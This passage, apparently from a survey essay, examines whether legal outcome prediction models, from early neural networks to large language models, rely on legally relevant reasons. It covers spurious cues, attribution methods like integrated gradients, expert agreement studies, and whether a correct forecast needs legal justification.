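With four conditions, this is 400/16, or 25 claims. The network would be right in 2,375 of 2,400 cases, or about 99%, without using the other two conditions.

When Bench-Capon tested the networks on cases in which every unsuccessful claim failed exactly one condition, accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%. Training on such cases raised it to about 98% for the two networks that completed training. These networks also came closer to the true rules, but still set the pension age 15 years too low. Their accuracy on the original test hardly changed, so it could not be used to tell the better networks from the worse ones.

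Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). Their networks again reached about 99% accuracy on ordinary test cases, but they were right only about half the time on cases that depended only on age and sex, or only on distance and type of patient. Training on 50,000 cases instead of 2,400 raised overall accuracy to 99.8%, but accuracy on these special tests was still only 60 to 67%. When they instead used 50,000 training cases in which each unsuccessful claim failed only one condition, a network with one hidden layer scored 98.5% on the age and sex test and 97.2% on the distance and patient type test.

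The networks trained on the original 2,400 cases probably had other faults. On a test where each unsuccessful claim failed only one condition, the networks were right 71 to 73% of the time. A network that ignored two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would have scored about 83%.

Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with real legal rules. They reduced the Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases were right 98 to 99% of the time on an ordinary test. But the networks with three hidden layers had largely ignored one of the legal conditions, that the act can be attributed to the person who caused the damage. In cases where only this condition failed, the correct output was 0, but these networks gave an average of 0.875.

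In these experiments, a model ignores relevant facts, whereas with "represented" a model uses an irrelevant word. An ordinary accuracy test can miss either fault, and a researcher has to suspect the fault before designing a test for it. Bench-Capon knew which conditions to check because he had written them himself.

In *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, Bench-Capon later applied this lesson to the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues. He doubted that a legal expert would accept the words in one of its topics, which included "january", "february", "september" and "represented", as an explanation for a violation of Article 6. In the 2019 dataset, "represented" pointed towards "no violation" instead. Researchers therefore need to repeat a reliance test whenever they train a model on different cases.

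### Changing irrelevant details for large language models

Retraining a large language model without a suspect word is rarely practical, so researchers usually test what the model relies on by changing the prompt. They tend to change whole facts about a person or procedure rather than single words like those Ichim rejected.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 large language models from several countries on Chinese criminal cases. They produced 177,100 versions of the facts in 1,100 court documents by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out types of crime where a detail could matter legally, such as accepting bribes, where the defendant's occupation may be relevant.

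The researchers measured how often a model's answer changed, but a change alone does not prove reliance. A large language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Hu and colleagues therefore also checked whether a detail shifted prison sentences in a consistent direction across cases:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = constant + effect of the detail + effect of the case + error

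The effect of the case accounts for everything that stays the same between versions, such as the seriousness of the crime. If changing a detail had an effect of 0.05, it would lengthen sentences by about 5%.

Hu and colleagues found inconsistency and bias across the models, especially for demographic details such as sex and ethnicity. Neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on fairness. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. This may be because the real sentences contained similar biases, which a model could reproduce to improve its predictions.

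Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, obtained a more favourable result with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. In one version, the defendant expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. These details were legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. The details did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. Tests with many other models largely confirmed this result.

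The experiment also varied the precedent, which should affect the decision. Half of the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half received one that supported overturning it. GPT-4o followed the precedent it was given. Without this comparison, the lack of an effect from sympathy would be hard to interpret, since irrelevant details would also have no effect on a model that gave the same answer to every prompt.

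Varying the precedent also helps show whether GPT-4o was repeating a memorized decision. The appeal was based on a real case, and the actual decision may have been in GPT-4o's training data. If GPT-4o had just repeated that decision, it would have given the same answer whichever precedent it received.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses a similar idea to test predictions of which criminal statute applies. It pairs original facts with altered versions, each labeled with whether the correct statute should change. A model can fail by keeping the same prediction after a relevant change or by switching after an irrelevant one.

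*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested OpenAI models on multiple-choice legal questions with irrelevant sentences added. These sentences contained no legal terms, numbers or instructions. In one version they came before and after the question, and in another they were scattered through it. The task was to answer legal questions rather than predict court outcomes, but the results show that the same change can sometimes affect models in opposite directions, even when they come from the same company.

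## Comparing what the model uses with what a lawyer would cite

Deleting or inserting a word shows whether a model relies on it, but a researcher has to suspect that word first. Attribution methods instead score every word in a single case by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. The researcher can then check whether the highest-scoring passages are the ones a lawyer would cite.

### How integrated gradients scores words

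In a linear classifier, a word's contribution is its weight times its count. In the invented case with "bruises", "detained", "prosecutor" and "dismissed", the contributions were +1.2, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. They add up to 1.2, the difference between the scores of the full text (0.7) and an empty one (−0.5).

A neural model has no fixed weight for each word. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. But the gradient at the text itself can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

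Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by measuring the gradient at many points:

1. Choose a baseline that carries no information. For text, this usually means replacing the list of numbers that represents each word with zeros.
2. Move from the baseline to the real text in small, equal steps.
3. Compute the gradient for every input number at each step.
4. Average the gradients for each number and multiply by how far that number moved.

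As a formula, the score of input number i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

where F is the model's output, x is the real text and x′ is the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, the input moved by 2, and the score is 1, as it should be. The scores of all the inputs always add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps usually give a close approximation.

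Integrated gradients can reveal words that nobody had thought to test. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted the type of answer a question called for, and found that the name "charles" pushed the model towards "yes or no".

The scores do not show how words interact, and reasonable methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

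### From words to paragraphs

Santosh and colleagues applied integrated gradients to their models and compared the results with an expert's marks. They made the comparison by paragraph, because the court sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs. For a paragraph of n words with scores s₁ to sₙ, they computed

paragraph score = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / √n

Squaring the word scores favours paragraphs in which a few words have extreme scores. If one word in a 25-word paragraph scores 1 and the rest score 0, the paragraph scores 0.2. If all 25 words score 0.1, the paragraph scores 0.05, even though its word scores add up to 2.5 instead of 1.

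Squaring also removes the sign, so a word that pushes the model away from predicting a violation counts as much as one that pushes it towards predicting one. For task J, predicting whether the court found any violation, Ichim marked only paragraphs that suggested a violation. A model that correctly treated a paragraph as evidence for the government could therefore score lower for doing so.

The measure of agreement is precision@Oracle. If the expert marked k paragraphs in a case, the researcher takes the model's k highest-scoring paragraphs, calculates what share of them the expert also marked, and averages that share over the cases. "Oracle" means that k comes from the expert's marks. Suppose a case has 20 paragraphs and the expert marked six. If the model's top six include two of those, the score is 33%. Choosing six paragraphs at random would give 30% on average.

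The baseline model scored 29.73 on the test cases for task J, and random choice scored 28.22. The standard errors were above three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The same model had a macro-F1 of 81.23 for predicting outcomes.

The comparison used only 25 test cases, and five of them were inadmissible. The court never ruled on the merits of those five, so it is unclear which of their paragraphs a good model should have picked. Ichim also knew many of the decisions already.

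### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is the part of a text that a person or a method marks as the basis for a prediction. Its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model used) is separate from its plausibility (whether it convinces a reader).

Suppose a program predicts a violation in an Article 9 case, and an attribution method highlights "religious". If deleting the word changes the program's output, the highlight is faithful. It may also persuade a layperson, who knows that the case concerns freedom of religion and would expect to see the word. It would be less persuasive to a lawyer, because the word names no criterion that the court applies. The word describes both Eweida's claim, which succeeded, and Chaplin's, which failed.

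An explanation can also look legally sound without showing what the program used. For example, a highlighted paragraph about an employer who gave no reason for a ban might satisfy a lawyer, even if the program had based its prediction on the length of the text.

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, tried to build faithfulness into the model. It first selects about 30% of the paragraphs, then predicts from those alone which articles the applicant alleged. In the best version, using only the selected paragraphs lowered the F1 score, pooled over all articles, from 72.8 to 70.5. Using only the unselected paragraphs lowered it to 55.9.

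The selected paragraphs were therefore close to sufficient for the model, but they only partly matched those the legal expert chose. On 50 cases, the model scored 53.6 on the same measure as precision@Oracle, compared with 35.1 for random choice. The expert found that the models were easily misled by references to medical examinations, which they treated as support for Article 3, and by appeals to higher courts, which they treated as support for Article 5.

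The expert also observed that a few of the relevant paragraphs can be enough to justify an allegation, so a rationale that overlaps little with an expert's marks may still be convincing. Someone has to read the rationales to measure plausibility directly.

### Ten cases before a legal expert

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* reports an experiment of this kind. It used the LEGAL-BERT model that had reached an F1 of 0.77 on the corrected dataset. The researchers extracted rationales from this model with two methods:

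- **MaRC** gives each word a value between 0 and 1 that determines how far a blank token replaces it. It adjusts these values until the remaining text preserves the model's prediction, the removed text no longer supports it, and the remaining words form short connected passages.
- **ISR** combines seven ways of scoring words, including integrated gradients. It considers runs of at least five adjacent words or word pieces and, for each case, keeps the combination whose removal changes the model's output most.

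The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. Suppose the model gives a violation a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 for the extracts alone, 0.50 for the text without the extracts, and 0.40 when every word is masked. Masking every word lowers the probability by 0.50. Keeping only the extracts lowers it by 0.10, which preserves 0.40 of that 0.50, so the normalised sufficiency is 0.8. Removing the extracts lowers it by 0.40, so the normalised comprehensiveness is also 0.8.

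| | Random scoring | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

MaRC did well on both measures, but it optimises for nearly the same quantities that they measure. ISR barely beat random scoring on sufficiency, but it did better than MaRC when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the model. Which method appears more faithful therefore depends on the test used.

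For the legal evaluation, the researchers chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. One expert, who knew the article and the outcome, read the facts and marked the passages that supported the violation. A second expert, who did not know the cases, then saw only the extracts from each source and judged whether together they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

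ISR's extracts failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. The human selections were far more sufficient, although they were shorter overall than MaRC's. The first expert chose 91 passages totaling 3,959 tokens, while MaRC chose 168 totaling 5,183.

In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat and an eviction, for example, the second expert had 25 extracts from ISR to work with, such as "family . 12 . on 15" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". Fourteen of the 25 contain a paragraph number. The expert described the extracts as random words that made no sense.

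The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching judgments and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so a score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The best score was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Gemma 2 scored −0.23 on support. Showing the models examples of the expert's judgments did not produce reliable agreement. The test used only 30 sets of extracts, and all three language models date from 2024 or earlier.

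### A fault in the model or in the method

Broken fragments might come from a fault in the extraction method rather than in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that reliably distinguished a model's faults from those of the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical requirements for attribution methods.

The results from the ten cases give this objection some support. ISR and MaRC explained the same model, so the difference between nine failures and seven must come from the methods. ISR's developers had also tested it on much shorter texts. The second expert noticed that important terms sometimes appeared just before or after an extract. The model could have used a whole sentence about an eviction while ISR returned only a few words of it.

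The paragraph numbers in the *Malayevy* extracts have two possible explanations. Santosh and colleagues found that words at the start of sentences received high scores in their models, and suspected that the models were counting sentences. The model in the 2026 experiment may have done something similar, or the scoring methods may have favoured punctuation and numbers.

Santosh and colleagues compared whole paragraphs on task J, so a method that highlighted only half of a relevant sentence would still have pointed to the right paragraph. Broken fragments therefore cannot explain the poor result. Errors in the attribution scores could have put the wrong paragraphs first, but the models' response to the word "represented" and to missing paragraph numbers shows that they relied on legally irrelevant material. This evidence doesn't depend on any attribution method.

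### How far experts agree with each other

The words an expert marks as relevant are also an imperfect standard. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in the court's law, Ichim and Isabella Risini, to mark the relevant words in 40 cases. They marked each case separately for every article allegedly violated, which gave 76 case-article pairs. They predicted the outcomes themselves rather than justifying outcomes they were given.

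The experts' average kappa was 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. If two experts each marked 15% of the words in a case, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that about 35% of one expert's marked words were also among the other's, compared with 15% by chance.

Much of the disagreement came from missing information about the complaint. Kappa averaged 0.09 for allegations that the court's database had left out, compared with 0.28 for the others. It was also lower for Article 6, which contains many separate rights, because the experts did not know which of them the applicant had invoked. The experts also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs. Clearer instructions might therefore increase agreement, even if some differences of legal opinion remain.

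The experts agreed only modestly with each other, and the neural models agreed with each expert much less, with kappas of 0.09 to 0.12. In the example with 15% of the words marked, a kappa of 0.10 corresponds to an overlap of about 24%.

Giving a LEGAL-BERT model the text of the relevant article improved its predictions but barely changed its agreement with Ichim. Its F1 on the stricter score, which counts only alleged violations, rose from 58.4 to 61.4, while its kappa rose from 0.114 to 0.115. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons".

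Experts seem to agree more readily on which passages are not reasons. In preparation for the evaluation in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a group of legal experts judged 329 single extracts from five other cases. The majority found that 308 of them did not support the outcome. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.73 for MaRC's extracts and 0.53 for ISR's. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.24, because judging a given extract is easier than choosing passages from a long text, but they suggest that the rejection of most extracts was more than one lawyer's opinion.

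### Precedents and written reasons

In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) doubt that words are the right thing to compare. They argue that no generally accepted legal theory explains how individual words or sentences affect an outcome, while judges and lawyers routinely argue from earlier cases. They therefore measured which past cases influenced a model's predictions.

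The direct way to measure how much a model relies on a training case is to remove that case, retrain the model and see how much its error on a new case changes. Repeating this for more than 8,000 training cases would take too long. Valvoda and Cotterell instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the model's gradients without retraining. They compared the estimates with the precedents for each case, including those the judges had cited.

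The highest correlation Valvoda and Cotterell found was 0.18. The models' predictions correlated positively with precedents that had the same outcome as the new case, but for most other kinds of precedent the correlation was negligible or negative. Again, a higher F1 did not mean better agreement. Judges cite only some of the cases that could support a decision, so some mismatch is expected. Even so, Valvoda and Cotterell found a gap without relying on highlighted words.

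Large language models can give reasons in full sentences, which makes their explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assess and predict cases under Article 10, on freedom of expression. Three senior law students compared its assessments with the court's reasoning and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5.

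The average rating was 3.95 without special instructions and 4.45 with an expert's description of the four steps the court follows. With the description, the accuracy of the predictions fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case out of 22. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77% of the time.

One of the cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned printed material sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Unlawfulness alone is enough for a violation, but the model went on to the next step instead of predicting a violation on that ground, so what it wrote about lawfulness apparently did not determine its answer. Its internal reasoning averaged between about 1,700 and 3,600 tokens per case. OpenAI does not disclose that reasoning, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the published explanation.

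Newer language models were not adequate replacements for human evaluators either. Ratings from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average ratings for comprehensiveness. These correlations may understate how well the models did, because the students gave mostly 4s and 5s, and a correlation is hard to detect when ratings barely vary. But Raina and colleagues also found that the three models agreed more with each other than with the students, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

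### Training a model to hide the suspect signals

As part of a wider attempt to improve alignment, Santosh and colleagues trained the model so that a second classifier failed to detect the rejected words. They used three such classifiers, called discriminators, to penalise the model for encoding the rejected words, the respondent state or the length of the text.

The technique is called gradient reversal. Part of the model, the extractor, turns the text into a list of numbers that the outcome classifier and the discriminators both use. During training, each discriminator adjusts itself to reduce its errors. The program multiplies the correction by a negative number, −λ, before it reaches the extractor.

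The reversed correction makes the extractor change in the direction that increases the discriminators' errors. It is in effect trained to minimise

outcome error − λ₁ × state error − λ₂ × length error − λ₃ × word error

The values of λ set the weight of the penalties. The signals remain if these values are too small, but raising them too far may make the extractor discard useful information as well. For example, facts about overcrowded prisons can help identify a state, but they can also be the reason for a violation.

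The table compares the original model with two others. Both were trained without paragraph numbers, and one was also trained with all three penalties. The first four score columns show precision@Oracle, and the last shows macro-F1 for predicting the legal outcome or the alleged articles.

| Task | Random choice | Original model | Numbers removed | All penalties | Macro-F1, original → all penalties |
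|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 28.22 | 29.73 | 31.53 | 34.48 | 81.23 → 81.53 |
| B | 36.65 | 39.07 | 41.47 | 44.84 | 68.42 → 66.75 |
| A | 36.65 | 40.10 | 41.93 | 45.95 | 58.80 → 58.06 |
| A\|B | 36.65 | 41.36 | 41.86 | 44.91 | 68.23 → 69.26 |

Alignment improved slightly on every task, while predictions changed little. If an expert had marked six paragraphs in each case of task J, the original model would have found about 1.8 of them and the penalised model about 2.1. On every task, more than half of the penalised model's top paragraphs were ones the expert had not marked.

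Each penalty alone raised the score on task J by about two points over the model without paragraph numbers, but all three together raised it by only three points, so the signals probably overlap. The combined gain was statistically significant at the 5% level for tasks J, B and A, but not for A|B or for a second set of 25 cases for task J.

Ichim both chose the rejected words and marked the paragraphs for task J, so improvement on that task could partly reflect her personal view of what matters. The gains were similar on the other three tasks, which used a different expert's marks from the 2021 study by Chalkidis and colleagues. That expert marked support for the allegations rather than for the court's findings, so the marks fit task B better than tasks A and A|B.

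Ichim also rated highlighted texts from 40 cases, shown in random order, on a scale from −2 to 2. The penalties raised the average rating for using enough relevant words from 0.15 to 0.55, and for avoiding irrelevant ones from 0.475 to 0.625. Without the penalties, the high scores fell mostly on scattered single words, many of which the decision trees had also used. With the penalties, the scores spread over longer passages.

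Santosh and colleagues conjecture that alignment stayed so low because the model had partly moved to other spurious signals that their method could not reveal. This is plausible because many words in these texts carry overlapping information, as the decision trees for task B showed. A discriminator can also fail because the extractor has encoded a signal in a form that the outcome classifier can use but the discriminator cannot detect.

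The low scores do not establish the conjecture, because errors in integrated gradients, the squaring of word scores and disagreement between experts would all lower precision@Oracle even for a model that used only relevant facts. Xu and colleagues later measured agreement between experts, but on single words instead of paragraphs, and they tested models without these penalties, so their figures do not give an upper limit for the scores in the table.

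To test the conjecture, a researcher could collect the penalised model's highest-scoring words, ask an expert to sort them, and then delete or replace the ones the expert rejects to see whether the predictions change. Santosh and colleagues expect any remaining signals to be increasingly subtle, perhaps too subtle for legal experts to recognise.

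## Whether a correct forecast needs legal reasons

Santosh and colleagues treat reliance on legally irrelevant words as a fault to correct, but someone who only wants to know how a case will end may see nothing wrong with it.

### The case for indifference

Suppose a client can claim €10,000 and suing costs €3,000 whatever happens. On average, suing pays if the chance of winning is above 30%. This calculation does not depend on the reasons behind the forecast. If a stray word or the judge's name predicted the chance of winning more accurately than a lawyer's analysis, a client who ignored that prediction would lose money.

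The case for ignoring whether a forecast has legal reasons is stronger if judges respond to more than the law. Legal realists believe that they do. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues found that the facts predicted outcomes better than the section on the law, and they took this as support for the realist view that judges respond mainly to the facts. If the realists are right, a forecaster who considered only legal reasons would miss part of what influences judges.

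The 2016 results are weak evidence for legal realism, because many of the cases had no section on the law and the court's own staff had written the facts. Pasquale and Cashwell call the finding trivial, since a court whose decisions did not depend on the facts would be lawless. They add that national courts usually settle disputes that have a clear legal answer, so few of these reach Strasbourg and the law looks less important there than it is.

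### Custody rulings and asylum decisions

Studies of individual judges provide better evidence. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. A language model extracted facts from each decision, such as each parent's request and any history of abuse. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

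The best single-judge model had a macro-F1 of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the best general model, which had at least 14 times as many rulings to learn from. But in one run with random forests, which combine many decision trees, four of the 13 single-judge models scored below the general one, and in another run two did. The judge whose model scored highest in both runs had only 63 test rulings. Each decision also covered 1.8 children on average, so unless Zambrano kept siblings in the same set, a model could have been trained on one child and tested on a sibling.

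These scores come from different judges' cases, and some judges may have had easier ones. Zambrano also tested the models on other judges' cases and reports that the patterns did not transfer, which is better evidence that the judge matters.

Even so, the result gives little support to forecasting from words with no legal content. French law lists factors for judges to consider in custody cases but does not rank them, so two judges can weigh a child's wishes differently and both stay within the law. Zambrano's single-judge models used the same kinds of facts as the general model, most of which a lawyer would cite.

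Zambrano also draws on an asylum study that comes closer to the case for indifference. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, analysed 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. Some judges granted every claim and others granted none. The overall grant rate was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012. A random forest predicted outcomes with an F1 of 89.8, and according to Zambrano, it relied more on institutional data, especially the hearing date and the judge's identity, than on credibility or the legal grounds for the claim. On 592 decisions by six judges with unusually high or low grant rates, F1 rose to 93.8. Three of the six had rejected every claim, so knowing which judge heard the case was enough to predict the outcome for those three.

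Legal grounds may rank low because they reveal little about the outcome. The Refugee Convention recognises five grounds of persecution: race, religion, nationality, political opinion and membership of a particular social group. A claim based on religion can be strong or weak, so knowing the ground helps little with prediction. The same is true of the word "religious" in Article 9 cases. The measure of importance can also favour features with many possible values, such as the judge or the year. The low ranking of credibility is harder to explain, because refugee claims often depend on whether the judge believes the claimant.

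Zambrano concludes that the outcome depends more on the luck of which judge hears the claim than on its merits. Barale and colleagues do not go that far, because judges may specialise in certain kinds of claim and the dataset contains only published decisions. In their view, a model can be accurate without using legal factors even if the decisions were fair. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.54% of the variability in US asylum decisions to partisanship, so the Canadian pattern is not isolated.

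### Whether the correlation lasts

A correlation helps a litigant only if it continues. The rule based on "represented" was right in 75.5% of cases only because the word was much rarer in cases with a violation than in the others. Suppose the court changed its layout so that the word appeared in 17% of both groups. With equal numbers of each, the rule would be right in

(0.83 + 0.17) / 2 = 50%

of cases. A change of house style would make it worthless, although the law had stayed the same.

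Similarly, according to Zambrano, France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, typically introduces an appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects the appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the ruling. Zambrano suspects that such cues explain why earlier researchers scored up to 98.6 on the court's decisions.

Changes in which cases people bring can also break a correlation. If a popular forecasting tool encouraged people with weaker fair-trial complaints to apply, and more of these complaints passed the admissibility stage, the high success rate of fair-trial complaints would fall. Pasquale and Cashwell warn that such tools would influence the legal system as well as report on it.

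A forecast based on legal reasons can also stop working. As Bench-Capon points out, courts create new rules and reinterpret old cases, so a rule that fits every past decision may not be the one a court applies next. But someone who knows why a forecast works can tell when to stop trusting it. For example, they would stop trusting a forecast that depends on one judge's habits when that judge retires, or one that depends on page layout when the layout changes.

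### Forecasts from documents written before the judgment

The litigant also needs a forecast before the court gives judgment. The models that Medvedeva and colleagues trained on Strasbourg cases usually did much worse with the court's early summaries than with the final facts. Medvedeva and McBride report an accuracy of 65 to 68% for these early forecasts, and 75% for a previous experiment with a larger set of early summaries.

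Results for other courts are similar. Medvedeva and McBride list accuracies of 67% for forecasts based on plaintiffs' claims and 61% for forecasts based on complaint documents. Across the 12 papers that used suitable data, performance ranged from 56 to 79%.

*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that forecasts the outcomes of pending Strasbourg cases and later shows the forecasts beside the court's decisions. This is a stricter test than predicting old cases, because nobody knows the outcomes when the program makes its forecasts.

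Even the early summaries come too late for someone deciding whether to apply, because the court publishes them only for some of the applications it has accepted for examination. They could still help an applicant decide whether to settle. A forecast made before applying would have to use the applicant's own account, usually in the language of the applicant's country.

A litigant has to forecast from text available before the decision, so they can't use clues from the layout of a finished decision, such as the word "represented". This removes much of the case for not caring whether a correct forecast has legal reasons. The litigant can still use signals such as the subject of the complaint, the respondent state and sometimes the judge.

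### Forecasting for a party

How much legal reasons matter depends on what these programs are used for. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, distinguish three uses: estimating a litigant's chances, studying what influences judges, and supporting judges in their decisions.

An insurer with thousands of claims can do well with forecasts that are right on average. A litigant has only one case and can often still change it by finding new evidence, dropping a weak complaint or settling. Relying on correlations can lead to bad choices here. For example, an applicant who thought that "represented" caused the court to find no violation would wrongly conclude that they should dismiss their lawyer.

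Medvedeva and McBride think that people without a lawyer need an explanation grounded in law to understand a forecast. They consider it desirable but not essential for lawyers, because lawyers should explain the likely outcome themselves. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that relying on forecasts may encourage lawyers to build their strategy on something other than the merits.

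French law also restricts forecasts based on the judge. Since 2019, it has prohibited anyone from reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano replaced the names with code words and kept them apart from the outcomes.

### Studying how courts behave

A researcher studying bias looks for legally irrelevant predictors because they may be evidence of bias. The researcher then has to show that the pattern comes from the judges and not from the documents or the mix of cases.

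In an experiment that Zambrano recounts, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted Strasbourg outcomes with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. This could be because some judges are more inclined than others to find violations. But the surnames also help identify the respondent state, since the judge elected for that state sits in every Chamber case against it, and they roughly indicate the year, since judges serve limited terms.

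The most direct way to test whether judges are consistent is to give several of them the same case. Zambrano considers this impractical because judges tend to resent the suggestion that they are inconsistent. However, 31 US federal judges did something similar in the experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated.

Bench-Capon describes a dilemma in moving a program from research into court. If past decisions were biased, the program has to reproduce the bias to predict them well, but a court should not want a program that does so. Pasquale and Cashwell see a similar conflict among private users. An analyst who finds that judges are biased against certain claimants could sell the finding to lawyers, who might then turn those claimants away even when their claims are good.

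### Sorting cases for a court

Pasquale and Cashwell object to using predictions to decide which complaints a court takes first, because irrelevant factors should not influence a legal decision. They also argue that due process entitles people to have their cases heard on their own merits, and that a program denies them this if it assigns a case to a broad category on grounds nobody can state.

One reply is that sorting affects only when the court hears a case, not who wins. A court with a backlog has to take its cases in some order, and the date of arrival isn't a legal reason either.

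But taking cases in order of arrival puts everyone under the same known rule, and anyone can check whether the court has followed it. If a program relied on hidden correlations, one group of applicants might wait longer without finding out. Waiting can itself harm an applicant, such as a prisoner in an overcrowded cell. A program trained on past successes might also put unusual complaints last, including good ones like the vegan detainee's.

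### What a bare prediction is worth to a judge

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that judges cannot even use a prediction without legal reasons to learn what their colleagues would probably decide. Suppose 80% of a program's "violation" predictions were correct in testing. It takes two further steps to conclude that there is an 80% chance of a violation in the case before the judge.

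Whether a program that predicted past cases will also predict future ones depends on judges continuing to decide on the same grounds and on the mix of cases staying the same. Requiring that the program was also right for the right reasons seems too strict, since it can keep predicting correctly from a legally irrelevant pattern if that pattern persists. But if it wasn't right for the right reasons, there is little basis for expecting it to keep working.

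The step from a group of cases to a single one is harder. Bex and Prakken compare it to drawing a ball from the top of an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only the proportions should expect red, but someone who also knows that the blue balls went in last and that nobody shook the urn should expect blue. A judge who has read the file is like the second person, because the file contains information that the 80% figure doesn't include.

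Suppose that 60 of 100 cases are clear and the program gets them all right, while the other 40 are hard and it gets half of them right. It is right 80% of the time overall, but no better than a coin toss in the hard cases. A judge has to study a case to find out whether it is clear or hard, and Bex and Prakken conclude that the judge might then as well ignore the prediction.

This conclusion is too strong. A judge could treat the prediction as one more piece of evidence about what colleagues would do. Say the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that they would find a violation, and the program predicts "violation" in 80% of cases with a violation and 20% of the rest. If it predicts a violation here, the chance rises to

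(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

But the calculation assumes that the program's error rates apply to cases that look like this one to the judge. If the prediction came from the word "represented", it adds nothing to what the judge already knows. The judge can't tell whether the prediction adds anything without knowing which words the program used.

Bex and Prakken consider several possible solutions to the problem. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of case would help, but the groups may be too small, and choosing legally meaningful groups already requires a model of the relevant reasons. The program's confidence score doesn't solve the problem either, because a program can give a wrong forecast a high score.

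They also reject the comparison with medicine, where a doctor may have good reason to consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than people do. Examining the cells can establish whether a patient has cancer. A legal predictor only predicts what a judge will do, which is a different task from deciding the case. Past judges may have been wrong, so a prediction can match a judge's decision even when that decision is incorrect.

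In routine cases, reviewers can sometimes establish which decisions were wrong. Bench-Capon cites a Dutch study that suggested an error rate above 20% for a form of social assistance, and a British parliamentary report that put the rate at 50% for a disability benefit. A program that perfectly reproduced the British decisions would be wrong half the time. But with error rates this high, a program could in principle make fewer mistakes than officials do.

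In their later paper, Bex and Prakken accept part of this argument. They see no objection in principle to relying on predictions when the aim is to reduce errors in the long run, provided research shows that errors do fall. A bank reasons this way when it grants loans by statistical category. Bex and Prakken doubt that most legal procedures have this aim, since a claimant is entitled to a fair decision in the case at hand. If judges always followed the program, they would all agree, but they would also repeat its mistakes.

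### Reasons that others can check

For Bench-Capon, the explanation matters more than the decision. When a court adopts a new rule, no separate fact shows whether the rule was correct. It succeeds if it survives appeal and other lawyers come to accept it, so the court has to justify it. Counting similar past cases is not enough, because the current case may be different.

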